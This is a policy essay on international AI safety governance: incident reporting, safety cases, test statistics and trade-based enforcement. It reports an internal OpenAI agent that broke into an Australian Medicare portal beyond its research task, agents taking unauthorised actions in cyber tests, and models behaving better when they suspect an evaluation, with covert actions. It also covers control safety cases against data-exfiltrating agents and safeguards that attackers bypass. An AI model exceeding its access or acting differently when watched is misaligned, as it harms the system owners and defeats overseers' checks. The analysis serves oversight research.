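Governments can learn which models exist through registration and what has gone wrong through incident reports. The Oxford statement calls for incident tracking but does not say that companies must report anything, so an official could track incidents by reading newspapers. The Venice statement does ask for incident reporting, without defining an incident or setting a deadline.

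The definition of an incident determines most of what a regulator will hear about. The experts in London distinguished definitions based on damage, such as deaths or destroyed property, from those that also include near misses. They disagreed about whether deliberate misuse counts when the system works as its makers intended, and whether a gradual harm such as job losses can be an incident. Officials miss early warnings if the definition is too narrow, but could get more trivial reports than they can handle if it is too broad.

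Companies also have good reasons not to report incidents, because a report can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Heavy penalties may make them more secretive. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. That would keep the paperwork manageable, but companies would decide whether to report their own near misses.

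The laws in California and New York mostly concern severe harm. California's critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control or by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), and harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

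### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The case is a good test of incident reporting because nobody died, no criminal was using the agent, and the government depended on OpenAI to disclose the breach.

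The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

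| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
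| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". His complaint is fair, particularly since the defence minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Yet OpenAI had described formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call in a Future of Life Institute survey the previous November, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The survey found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

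A legal deadline would have removed only part of the 83-day delay. Deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred. If OpenAI discovered this one on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August, so Australia would have known two to four weeks sooner. Such a deadline could not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. For the same reason, OpenAI could not have met a deadline that ran from the breach itself.

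The reporting laws elsewhere might not have applied to such a case. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, so the breach probably falls outside California's definition. The EU's voluntary code of practice fits better, because it gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But that report goes to the Commission's AI Office, so Australia would still have had to wait for somebody to pass it on.

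The IDAIS measures have similar gaps. A register, most likely an American one, might have recorded the model, but it would not have revealed the break-in. The Venice agreements could have given Australia a right to be told about it, if both governments had joined and had agreed that a near miss counts. The London statement, published by Tsinghua AIR, calls on governments and industry to share "AI-enabled cyber threat indicators", meaning signs of an attack such as a suspicious internet address. The sharing is meant to help expose misuse by criminals and terrorists, whereas in the Australian case the agent was doing a routine research task for its own developer.

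### Tripwires and contingency plans

OpenAI took 54 days to notice, and a delay like that is a problem for a tripwire. A useful tripwire has an observable sign, a threshold that triggers it, and an automatic response. For a research agent, the sign might be an attempt to run commands on a computer that isn't on an approved list. A single attempt would stop the run, save the records and wake an engineer. If the run turned out to be harmless, the engineer could restart it in the morning and would lose a few hours of work.

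A tripwire responds to what a model does, while an early-warning threshold concerns what it can do. A developer might learn from the threshold that its model is good at hacking, and the tripwire would stop the model if it later started to hack. The London experts compared tripwires to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall past a level set in advance, so that nobody has to argue about the level during a crash.

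Setting a tripwire's threshold is difficult for AI because agents do many odd but harmless things. If a tripwire stopped every run that hit an error message, engineers would soon get annoyed and switch it off. If it waited for proof of damage, it would be little better than the review OpenAI carried out in August. Since IDAIS left the term undefined, a state could write down almost anything and call it a tripwire. The idea can still be put into practice, at least for actions that software can log, such as connecting to a forbidden server.

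A contingency plan covers what people do once an incident is too large for an automatic stop. It should say who is in charge, which duty officer answers at night, which systems to disconnect, and which foreign governments to call. It must also say who informs the public. In the Australian messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

One part of that plan, a round-the-clock telephone line for AI developers, would have cost almost nothing. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 in the morning in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they didn't begin to deal with it for almost 36 hours. A telephone line would have removed that delay and perhaps most of the nine days before the prime minister's office heard. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, a problem that requiring companies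 to report would not fix.

Plans also need to be rehearsed, because staff forget their training or the plan becomes obsolete as models improve. According to The Future Society, many organisations have response plans they have never tested, while airlines and nuclear operators must rehearse theirs. The Venice signatories wanted a global contingency plan but did not mention exercises. Such a plan would need them between countries, with real officials on the telephone.

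### Australia's reply

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach, though it did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour means, roughly, a system pursuing something its makers did not intend. That definition would clearly cover the Medicare case, even without any damage. Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something is a weak commitment, but the government went further in its announcement. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that it plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".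 The government expects to legislate in 2027.

The government also wants to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. This addresses the fear that companies will hide incidents if they expect to be punished. The outlet reports that the agent broke no existing Australian law and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to face consequences for this breach.

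OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they support compulsory reporting of incidents involving agents, according to the Romanian news article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*. As of November, the government had not set the reporting period. When the period starts will matter at least as much as how long it is, because a company that must report within days of discovering an incident can still take months to discover it.

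## Testing, audits and safety cases

Governments can learn from registers and incident reports which models exist and what has already gone wrong, but not whether a new model is safe to release. The IDAIS scientists want developers to supply evidence that it is safe, and any remaining doubt to count against the developer.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, for example whether it would help an amateur make a virus more contagious. Under the scientists' rule, the developer could not release the model while that doubt remained.

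The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) says that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out, from their own tests, that their new models might help people create biological weapons. All three added stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. They treated doubt as a reason for caution, as the scientists want, but each company decided for itself how much caution was enough.

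The IDAIS statements differ on whom a developer has to convince. The Oxford statement names regulators. The Beijing statement says developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, but does not name an audience. The Venice statement requires developers to satisfy domestic authorities with an analysis that would also convince "the scientific community". Scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is and have no formal way to give a collective verdict. In practice an official would have to appoint a panel, and the choice of members could decide the outcome.

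The standard of proof is also loose. IDAIS gave three examples at Beijing: "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". For the red line on self-copying, they would work roughly like this:

- In an empirical evaluation, testers put the model in a replica of the company's network, give it the chance to copy itself, and count how often it succeeds.
- A quantitative guarantee is a number with a stated confidence, such as a chance of less than one in a million per day that the model makes a copy.
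- A mathematical proof would show that no input at all can lead to a copy, provided the hardware and software work as described.

Nobody can write such a proof for a large language model, but Concordia AI reports that one project at the Shanghai AI Laboratory explores formal proofs about the code that AI agents write, which is much easier to prove things about than the agents themselves. The Beijing statement joins its three examples with "or", so a developer could meet the request with evaluations alone.

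Politicians and scholars outside the dialogues have since taken up the demand for evidence before release. The 22 leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 also want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) began from a British finding that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. The tests did no known harm, but the agents took these actions while their testers were watching.

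### Before and after release

The Venice signatories wanted auditors to have enough access to a developer's "staff, systems and records" to verify its claims. An auditor needs all three. With the system, the auditor can run new tests, including on a version without safeguards. The records show which tests the developer ran but didn't report. If a developer announces 300 clean results, the records might show that it ran 400 trials and dismissed the failures as technical errors. Staff can explain why the failures were dismissed.

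A developer could satisfy a weaker rule by letting an outside firm use the public version of its chatbot for a week, but the firm would learn little that an ordinary user couldn't.

The IDAIS Shanghai summary extends monitoring to the period before deployment. Companies use their new models internally for weeks or months before customers get them. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was one of these internal models, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered it.

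NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese portal, is more detailed. It lists third-party assessment before deployment, a way to switch the model off at any time, and compulsory disclosure of risks. It is weaker evidence than the organisers' own summary, though its details are close to what the same group had asked for at Venice.

None of these duties includes a method for drawing a conclusion from test results. The Venice signatories wrote that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model" and asked developers of the most capable models for a safety case instead.

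### A safety case from claim to review

Safety cases come from older industries. The World Economic Forum takes its definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence, and British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms also have to write safety cases.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could write a safety case about cyberattacks. Several of the researchers came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. In the template's notation, each claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest directly on evidence. The template is for an *inability* argument, which is that the model is safe because it isn't good enough at hacking to pose a significant risk. The company network example below illustrates how a developer might fill in the template.

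1. **The claim.** The developer states that the model, released in a particular way, does not have cyber abilities that pose an unacceptable risk. The setting is part of the claim because a model that can run programs on the open internet is more dangerous than the same model in a chat window.
2. **The argument.** The developer lists the ways in which someone could do serious harm with the model. One might be an amateur who uses it to break into a company and lock its files for ransom. The argument is that the model is too weak to make any item on the list much more likely.
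3. **The evidence.** Nobody can test a model by attacking real companies, so the developer designs proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. For the ransom example, the model might have to enter a simulated office network and reach the file server. The developer describes the tools and time the model had, and reports how often it succeeded.
4. **The assumptions.** The case works only if the list of attacks is complete and the proxy task is no harder than the real thing. The testers must also have got the model's best performance out of it. If they gave it poor tools, its failure says more about the tools.
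5. **The review.** Someone who did not write the case looks for the weakest link. A reviewer might notice that the model had one hour per task when a criminal would let it run for a week. The developer then has to repeat the test or narrow the claim.

A list of benchmark scores lacks the last two steps. A reader who sees only a score of 12% on a hacking test can't tell whether it is reassuring. A safety case has to explain why it is, and the reader can disagree with a particular step.

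The template falls short of the Venice demand in one respect, because it doesn't provide the "quantitative analysis" IDAIS asked for. It ends in a judgement that the risk is acceptable, with no overall probability of harm. A developer could quantify some steps, such as the success rate on the proxy tasks, but it would be much harder to estimate the chance that the list of attacks is incomplete.

Inability arguments also stop working once models become capable. If a system, like the one the London signatories described, can break into every major operating system, its developer can't claim that the system is bad at hacking. The developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, and safeguards have a poor record. According to CHAI, the Oxford signatories wrote in 2023 that malicious users could easily bypass existing safety filters. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found some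 improvement, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards about half the time.

A well-organised safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. It had a safety case prepared for the Ministry of Defence, whose definition of the term the World Economic Forum uses. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the fire risk and left many known hazards unresolved. Nimrods had flown for over thirty years, and they assumed the aircraft was safe and set out to document that. An AI company with a finished model and a release date has at least as much reason to assume its model is safe, so auditing the safety case matters as much as writing it.

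### What a clean test result can show

Many people would find 300 tests without a failure convincing. The mathematics is less generous.

Let *p* be the unknown chance that a model fails on any one trial, for example by giving real help to someone who asks how to make a nerve agent. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

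p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With *n* = 300, *p* is 0.0099, or about 1%. A model that fails in 1% of trials would still pass 300 in a row about one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For large *n*, *p* is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
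|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A 1% bound on a chatbot's failure rate is excellent for restaurant recommendations but poor for requests for help making nerve agents. If people make a million such requests, a failure rate just under 1% means almost 10,000 dangerous answers.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If a chemist needs ten minutes to judge each answer, the grading takes 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Software can grade some answers faster, but then the developer has to show that the software doesn't miss dangerous ones. If an agent needs an hour for each attempt at breaking out of a test network, a thousand copies running day and night would take about four months to complete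 three million attempts, and by then the company might have a newer model.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates expected of critical aircraft software. Besides testing, aircraft makers rely on simple designs, backup systems and knowledge of how the parts work. A language model has billions of parameters that nobody designed individually, so its developer has much less to rely on besides testing.

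The calculation also makes the developer's system look safer than it is, because it assumes that trials are a random sample of what users will do, while attackers keep changing their wording until something works. One finding is that attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, and a tester who tried every attack once would report about 7% rather than 50%.

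### When a model recognises the test

The rule of three also depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. If the model can tell the two apart, more trials may only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from public benchmarks and others from real use, including work by AI agents. They then asked various models how likely each prompt or transcript was to be a test.

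The answers were scored by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on agent tasks than on chats, which is unfortunate because several red lines, such as those on self-copying and cyberattacks, concern what agents do.

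The study shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they behave better as a result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, provides some evidence that they do. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and when the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models misbehaved less if they suspected a test and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

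Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, its chance of passing 300 trials would be about one in five million. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 trials can reveal the misbehaviour, and its chance of passing all 300 rises to 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If it recognises every test, it passes every trial, however many are run. After three million trials, the developer would announce a failure rate below one in a million when the real rate was 5%.

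The second full International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The Shanghai signatories were worried about the same problem.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real conversations, but better models may then spot subtler signs that they are being tested. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach. A hypothetical developer wants to use an agent inside the company and has to show that it won't smuggle out sensitive data. A team of people builds versions of the agent that try to steal the data, and the developer measures whether its monitoring catches them, rather than waiting to see whether the original agent behaves.

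The argument would then hold even if the agent tried to steal, so its good behaviour during tests no longer matters much. But the developer has to assume that the human team is at least as good at stealing as the agent. This is plausible for today's agents but becomes less so as they improve. The approach is also harder to apply to a model that the public can use, because the developer does not control its customers' computers.

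### Turning a vague line into a test

Testers cannot count failures until someone defines what a failure is. The Beijing red lines use words such as "unduly" and "substantially", which testers cannot score.

The most direct attempt to solve this in the dialogues' own circle is the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. For each kind of risk, a yellow line gives early warning of the red line, and each zone has a consequence:

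- **Green.** The developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow.** The developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who uses the model.
- **Red.** The developer suspends deployment, development or both.

One way to decide which tests matter is to identify the environment in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. For the Beijing red line against self-copying without approval, the environment might be a cloud account in which the model can rent computers. The threat could come from the model itself or from a user who tells it to spread. The model would need to be able to find its own files, start a new machine, move the files there and run them.

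A tester can score each step. A model might cross the yellow line if it completes every step when told to, and the red line if it does so without being told. Someone still has to choose these thresholds, but people can now debate whether they are set correctly.

The laboratory then tested 18 leading models. According to its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), none of them crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and for deception, though some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached yellow. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

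For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and they wrote that stronger claims would need more detailed study. Whether the models passed therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Most of the 18 fail if the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, but all of them pass if a regulator must show that a model is above it. The laboratory had no authority to impose either rule, especially on foreign companies.

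The results also became outdated quickly. The report put every model below the yellow line for cyberattacks in July 2025. Nine months later, the London signatories described newer systems that were far beyond that. A safety case that cited the 2025 result would therefore have needed an expiry date. The laboratory published version 1.5 of its technical report in February 2026, which added harder cyber scenarios, a test of self-copying with limited resources, and trials of ways to reduce the risks. It covered five of the original seven areas and left out biological and chemical weapons, where the first report's findings had been least certain.

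At the Seoul summit in 2024, Concordia AI called for an international network to test continuously for early-warning indicators, so that people would know if a model anywhere in the world was approaching a red line. A single laboratory can show that such testing works, but its thresholds do not bind anyone else.

### What the testing institutes agree on

AISI and its counterparts in nine other places, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, already have a network with a narrower purpose. Since November 2024, they have worked together on how to evaluate advanced AI. China is not a member. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead.

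UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the principles that the members agreed on and set out after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should check their transcripts for mistakes and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also state whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. A test in English may not reveal how the safeguards work in Swahili, so evaluators should consider other languages and cultures.

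These principles would improve any safety case. All of them concern how to test and report, though, and none says what result would be good enough. The members also disagreed, or had no settled view, on some basic matters:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm;
- which tests to run when time and money are short;
- how much to publish when the details could help somebody misuse a model;
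- how flexible a standard report form should be;
- how to test a whole system, with its tools and filters, rather than the bare model.

The first and last of these are serious gaps for anyone who wants safety cases. The cyber template starts from a theory of harm and makes a claim about a model in a particular setting. If evaluators don't agree that tests should start from a theory of harm, or don't know how to test a model in its setting, their results will be hard to fit into the template's argument.

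UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) offers some answers. It describes the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, finished in time for a meeting in Seoul, and three papers by network members. The Singaporean institute explained how to build realistic tests for whole systems. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back dangerous data and successful ways around safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change a decision, then start with cheap tests and go deeper where they find something.

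The French advice points to a weakness of most current testing. In many countries, no law lets officials stop a model's release, so even if a test shows that the model is dangerous, the company chooses what to do about it. Participants in a discussion that ITU summarised also complained that current testing concentrates on short-term performance and neglects long-term systemic risks. They suggested compulsory testing of high-risk systems before deployment.

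### What developers have to show by law

The European Union comes closest to the Venice design. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave. The July 2025 code of practice gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

Signatories to the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must explain in detail why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. This is effectively a safety case with its assumptions stated. The code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the developer shows that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The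 second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that offers unattractive terms might get no qualified applicants and so be exempt.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers apply mainly after release. The developer reports its reasons and goes ahead with the release, whereas the Venice signatories suggested that experts might have to approve the safety case first.

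| | Venice statement | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to show safety | The developer | The developer explains why the risks are acceptable |
| Form of the evidence | Quantitative safety case above an early-warning threshold | Model report, with evaluations and the conditions under which its reasoning fails |
| Outside checks | Auditors with access to staff, systems and records | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions, and evaluation by the Commission |
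| Approval before release | An option for states | None |

Britain has no such law, though its AISI is one of the best testing institutes in the world. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the British rules, including the lack of any duty to produce safety evidence before release, any independent verification of companies' claims, and any legal right for the government to examine a model. AISI sees new models early because companies let it. The committee points out that this guarantees neither access nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

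In the United States, Illinois has an audit law, while California's SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments. The Venice wording is a good standard for judging such laws. An auditor who sees only the documents the company chose can confirm that the company followed its own procedure, but can't tell whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model.

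AI companies now speak in favour of outside checks. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokerage firms fund that organisation and must follow its rules, and a federal agency supervises it. Without a similar supervisor, an AI body would depend on the companies it tests.

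On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) jointly commits the signatories to strict compliance with national safety standards and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The paragraph on developers is weaker, saying that they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could read this as permission to carry on as before.

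The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public collection of them. This would be useful even if the law didn't require it, since a reviewer could compare different developers' tests and notice what was missing.

### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs. This is earlier in development than the Venice signatories had asked for, and would help close the gap between training and release in their design.

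In a safety case written before training, when there is no model to test, the developer could predict the new model's abilities from smaller models, explain how it will contain the new one, and name the results that would make it pause training. If the model might turn out to be good at hacking, the developer could promise to test it after every tenth of the training run and to cut off its internet access if it breaks into a simulated office network during a test. A reviewer can check whether this plan is sensible and, later, whether the company followed it.

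Predictions are the weak part of a safety case written before training, because particular dangerous skills are hard to forecast. The case should therefore rely mainly on containment and stopping rules, and the developer would have to write another before release. In the Paris declaration, the companies made a similar but more modest promise to have ways of shutting down their models during training and internal use, as well as afterwards.

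A company that proposes a rule for itself also helps decide how strict it is. Reviewing a safety case internally would improve a developer's planning, but only an outside reviewer who could refuse permission would shift the burden of proof as the IDAIS scientists intended.

### If nobody can write a convincing case

Perhaps no developer can meet the Venice standard for its best models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that companies probably wouldn't meet such a standard in time if very capable AI arrived within a few years. He also doubted that they would stop when they failed. On this view, people who care about safety should put more effort into less demanding precautions that a company in a hurry might take.

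Stuart Russell takes the opposite view, that companies can comply by not building such systems yet. The Verge Today quotes him comparing AI companies to the developers of nuclear power, who in his account waited to build plants until they understood enough about the danger. A company's failure to show that its system is safe is no more reason to drop the requirement than an engineer's failure to show that a bridge will stand.

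Russell is right that the difficulty of proving safety is not evidence of safety, and the calculations above suggest that testing cannot come close to establishing some of the failure rates people would want. Greenblatt's argument is a prediction about what companies will do, so both can be right. A government that adopted the strict rule would have to enforce it against companies that had spent billions of dollars on a model, while their competitors abroad carried on. If it then granted exemptions, there would be no agreed standard for the models people were using.

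The standard could vary with the harm. The Venice text allows for this, since it requires little of models below the early-warning thresholds. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* prints a version of the statement in which the safety case must show a low probability of harm, and a regulator could specify how low. It might accept a failure rate of 1% for minor errors but demand one in a million for help with a pandemic virus.

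If the developer can't reach the second figure, the regulator could limit how many people use the model. Suppose the evidence supports only the 1% bound from 300 clean trials. If 50 vetted laboratories each make 20 risky requests, the expected number of dangerous answers is at most about ten, and the regulator knows who received them. If the developer instead releases the model to 200 million people and one in 10,000 makes a single risky request, the expected number is at most about 200, and the recipients are unknown.

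## International enforcement, market access and verification

A national regulator can stop a company on its own territory from releasing a dangerous model, but has no power over a laboratory abroad. The IDAIS statements mainly propose using trade to address this, with countries losing access to foreign markets if they fail to regulate AI properly. This could put real pressure on small and medium-sized countries, but much less on the United States or China. Enforcement would also require inspectors who can tell what a data centre has been computing, and nobody can yet do that reliably when a government wants to hide it.

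### What each group proposed

The IDAIS-Beijing statement makes the strictest proposal. A country would lose access to global markets if "an international audit" found that its rules fell short of global standards. The statement also calls for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, but does not describe any.

The Venice proposal starts with a more limited body, which would coordinate national safety authorities. Incentives and penalties would come later, and states would enforce the standards "mutually". On this wording, states would penalise each other, rather than being penalised by the body. IDAIS also wanted states to recognise each other's safety frameworks. That could be a useful incentive, because a developer whose safety case had passed in Japan might not have to write another one for Canada.

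The official summary of the Shanghai statement mentions a body for standards and verification but no penalties to accompany it. The Global Call's organisers propose an IAEA-style body but leave penalties to national governments.

### How a market-access condition would work

The Beijing signatories did not specify who would run the audit, who would pay for it or what an excluded country would lose. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, describes a similar scheme in more detail. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI meets international standards. The process would run roughly as follows:

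1. **Standard.** Governments agree on what a country's AI law must contain, for example a duty to submit a safety case and a regulator that can block a release.
2. **Audit.** The organisation's staff read the law, interview the regulator and check whether it has ever used its powers.
3. **Verdict.** The organisation certifies the country or explains what is missing.
4. **Exclusion.** Participating countries ban AI from uncertified countries, along with goods that have such AI in their supply chains. They may also stop selling those countries advanced chips.
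5. **Return.** An excluded country improves its rules and asks for a new audit.

In a stronger version of the scheme, a country must write the trade ban into its own law before it can get a certificate, and it would lose the certificate if it kept buying cheap models from an uncertified neighbour. Sanctions are often weak because every government would prefer others to bear the cost, and this rule addresses that problem.

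The auditors would need funding. The IAEA spends more than €150 million a year on nuclear verification, mostly from its members' contributions, which depend largely on national income. An AI organisation could also rely on members' contributions, or it could charge the countries it audits, but fees would give poorer countries a reason to stay out.

Because the penalty applies to a whole country, a careful developer in a country with weak laws would lose its foreign customers. A careless developer in a certified country would keep its foreign customers until that country's regulator caught it. Exclusion would also work less well against open-weight models. A government can forbid its banks and cloud companies to deal with the developer of a foreign chatbot, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

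### When the penalty is large enough

A country that cares only about money will comply if

p × V > C

where V is the yearly profit its companies make in participating markets, p is the chance that those markets really do exclude them, and C is the yearly cost of complying. C includes delayed releases as well as paperwork, minus whatever the country thinks it gains from safer AI.

Suppose the AI companies of a medium-sized country make $10 billion a year abroad, with $4 billion from the United States, $2 billion from China and $4 billion from everywhere else. Complying would cost $3 billion.

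| Participating markets | Profit at stake (V) | Chance of exclusion (p) | Expected loss | Does the country comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10 billion | 100% | $10 billion | Yes |
| All except the US | $6 billion | 100% | $6 billion | Yes |
| All except the US and China | $4 billion | 100% | $4 billion | Yes, just |
| All except the US and China | $4 billion | 50% | $2 billion | No |

Without the two largest AI powers, the penalty barely exceeds the cost of compliance, C, and it stops working if the remaining members seem half-hearted about enforcing it. Countries could lower C by recognising each other's frameworks. If that saved this country's companies $1.5 billion a year in duplicate safety cases, the country would comply even in the last row.

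The calculation is different for a country that dominates the industry. Suppose its developers make $50 billion a year in participating markets, but its government thinks the lead it would lose by complying is worth $80 billion. It will refuse to join even if its developers are certain to be excluded from those markets. Exclusion may not be certain, since the members' own hospitals, banks and programmers use the dominant country's models. If losing those models would cost the members $60 billion a year, the dominant country knows they will be tempted to postpone the ban.

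The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which the Global Call's organisers cite as a precedent, shows that trade measures can work. Its members had to stop importing the listed chemicals, and later some products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. This made staying out expensive, and eventually every country joined. But the United States and the main European producers had been part of the treaty from the start. An AI agreement without the United States and China would lack the main producers of the technology it was meant to control.

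Smaller countries do have one strong source of leverage in AI hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms, two of them South Korean, make the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory refuse to supply any country that failed an audit, but Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to cut off its supply.

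### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating imports from one member worse than the same imports from another. A ban on AI from uncertified countries does that, so it would need an exception.

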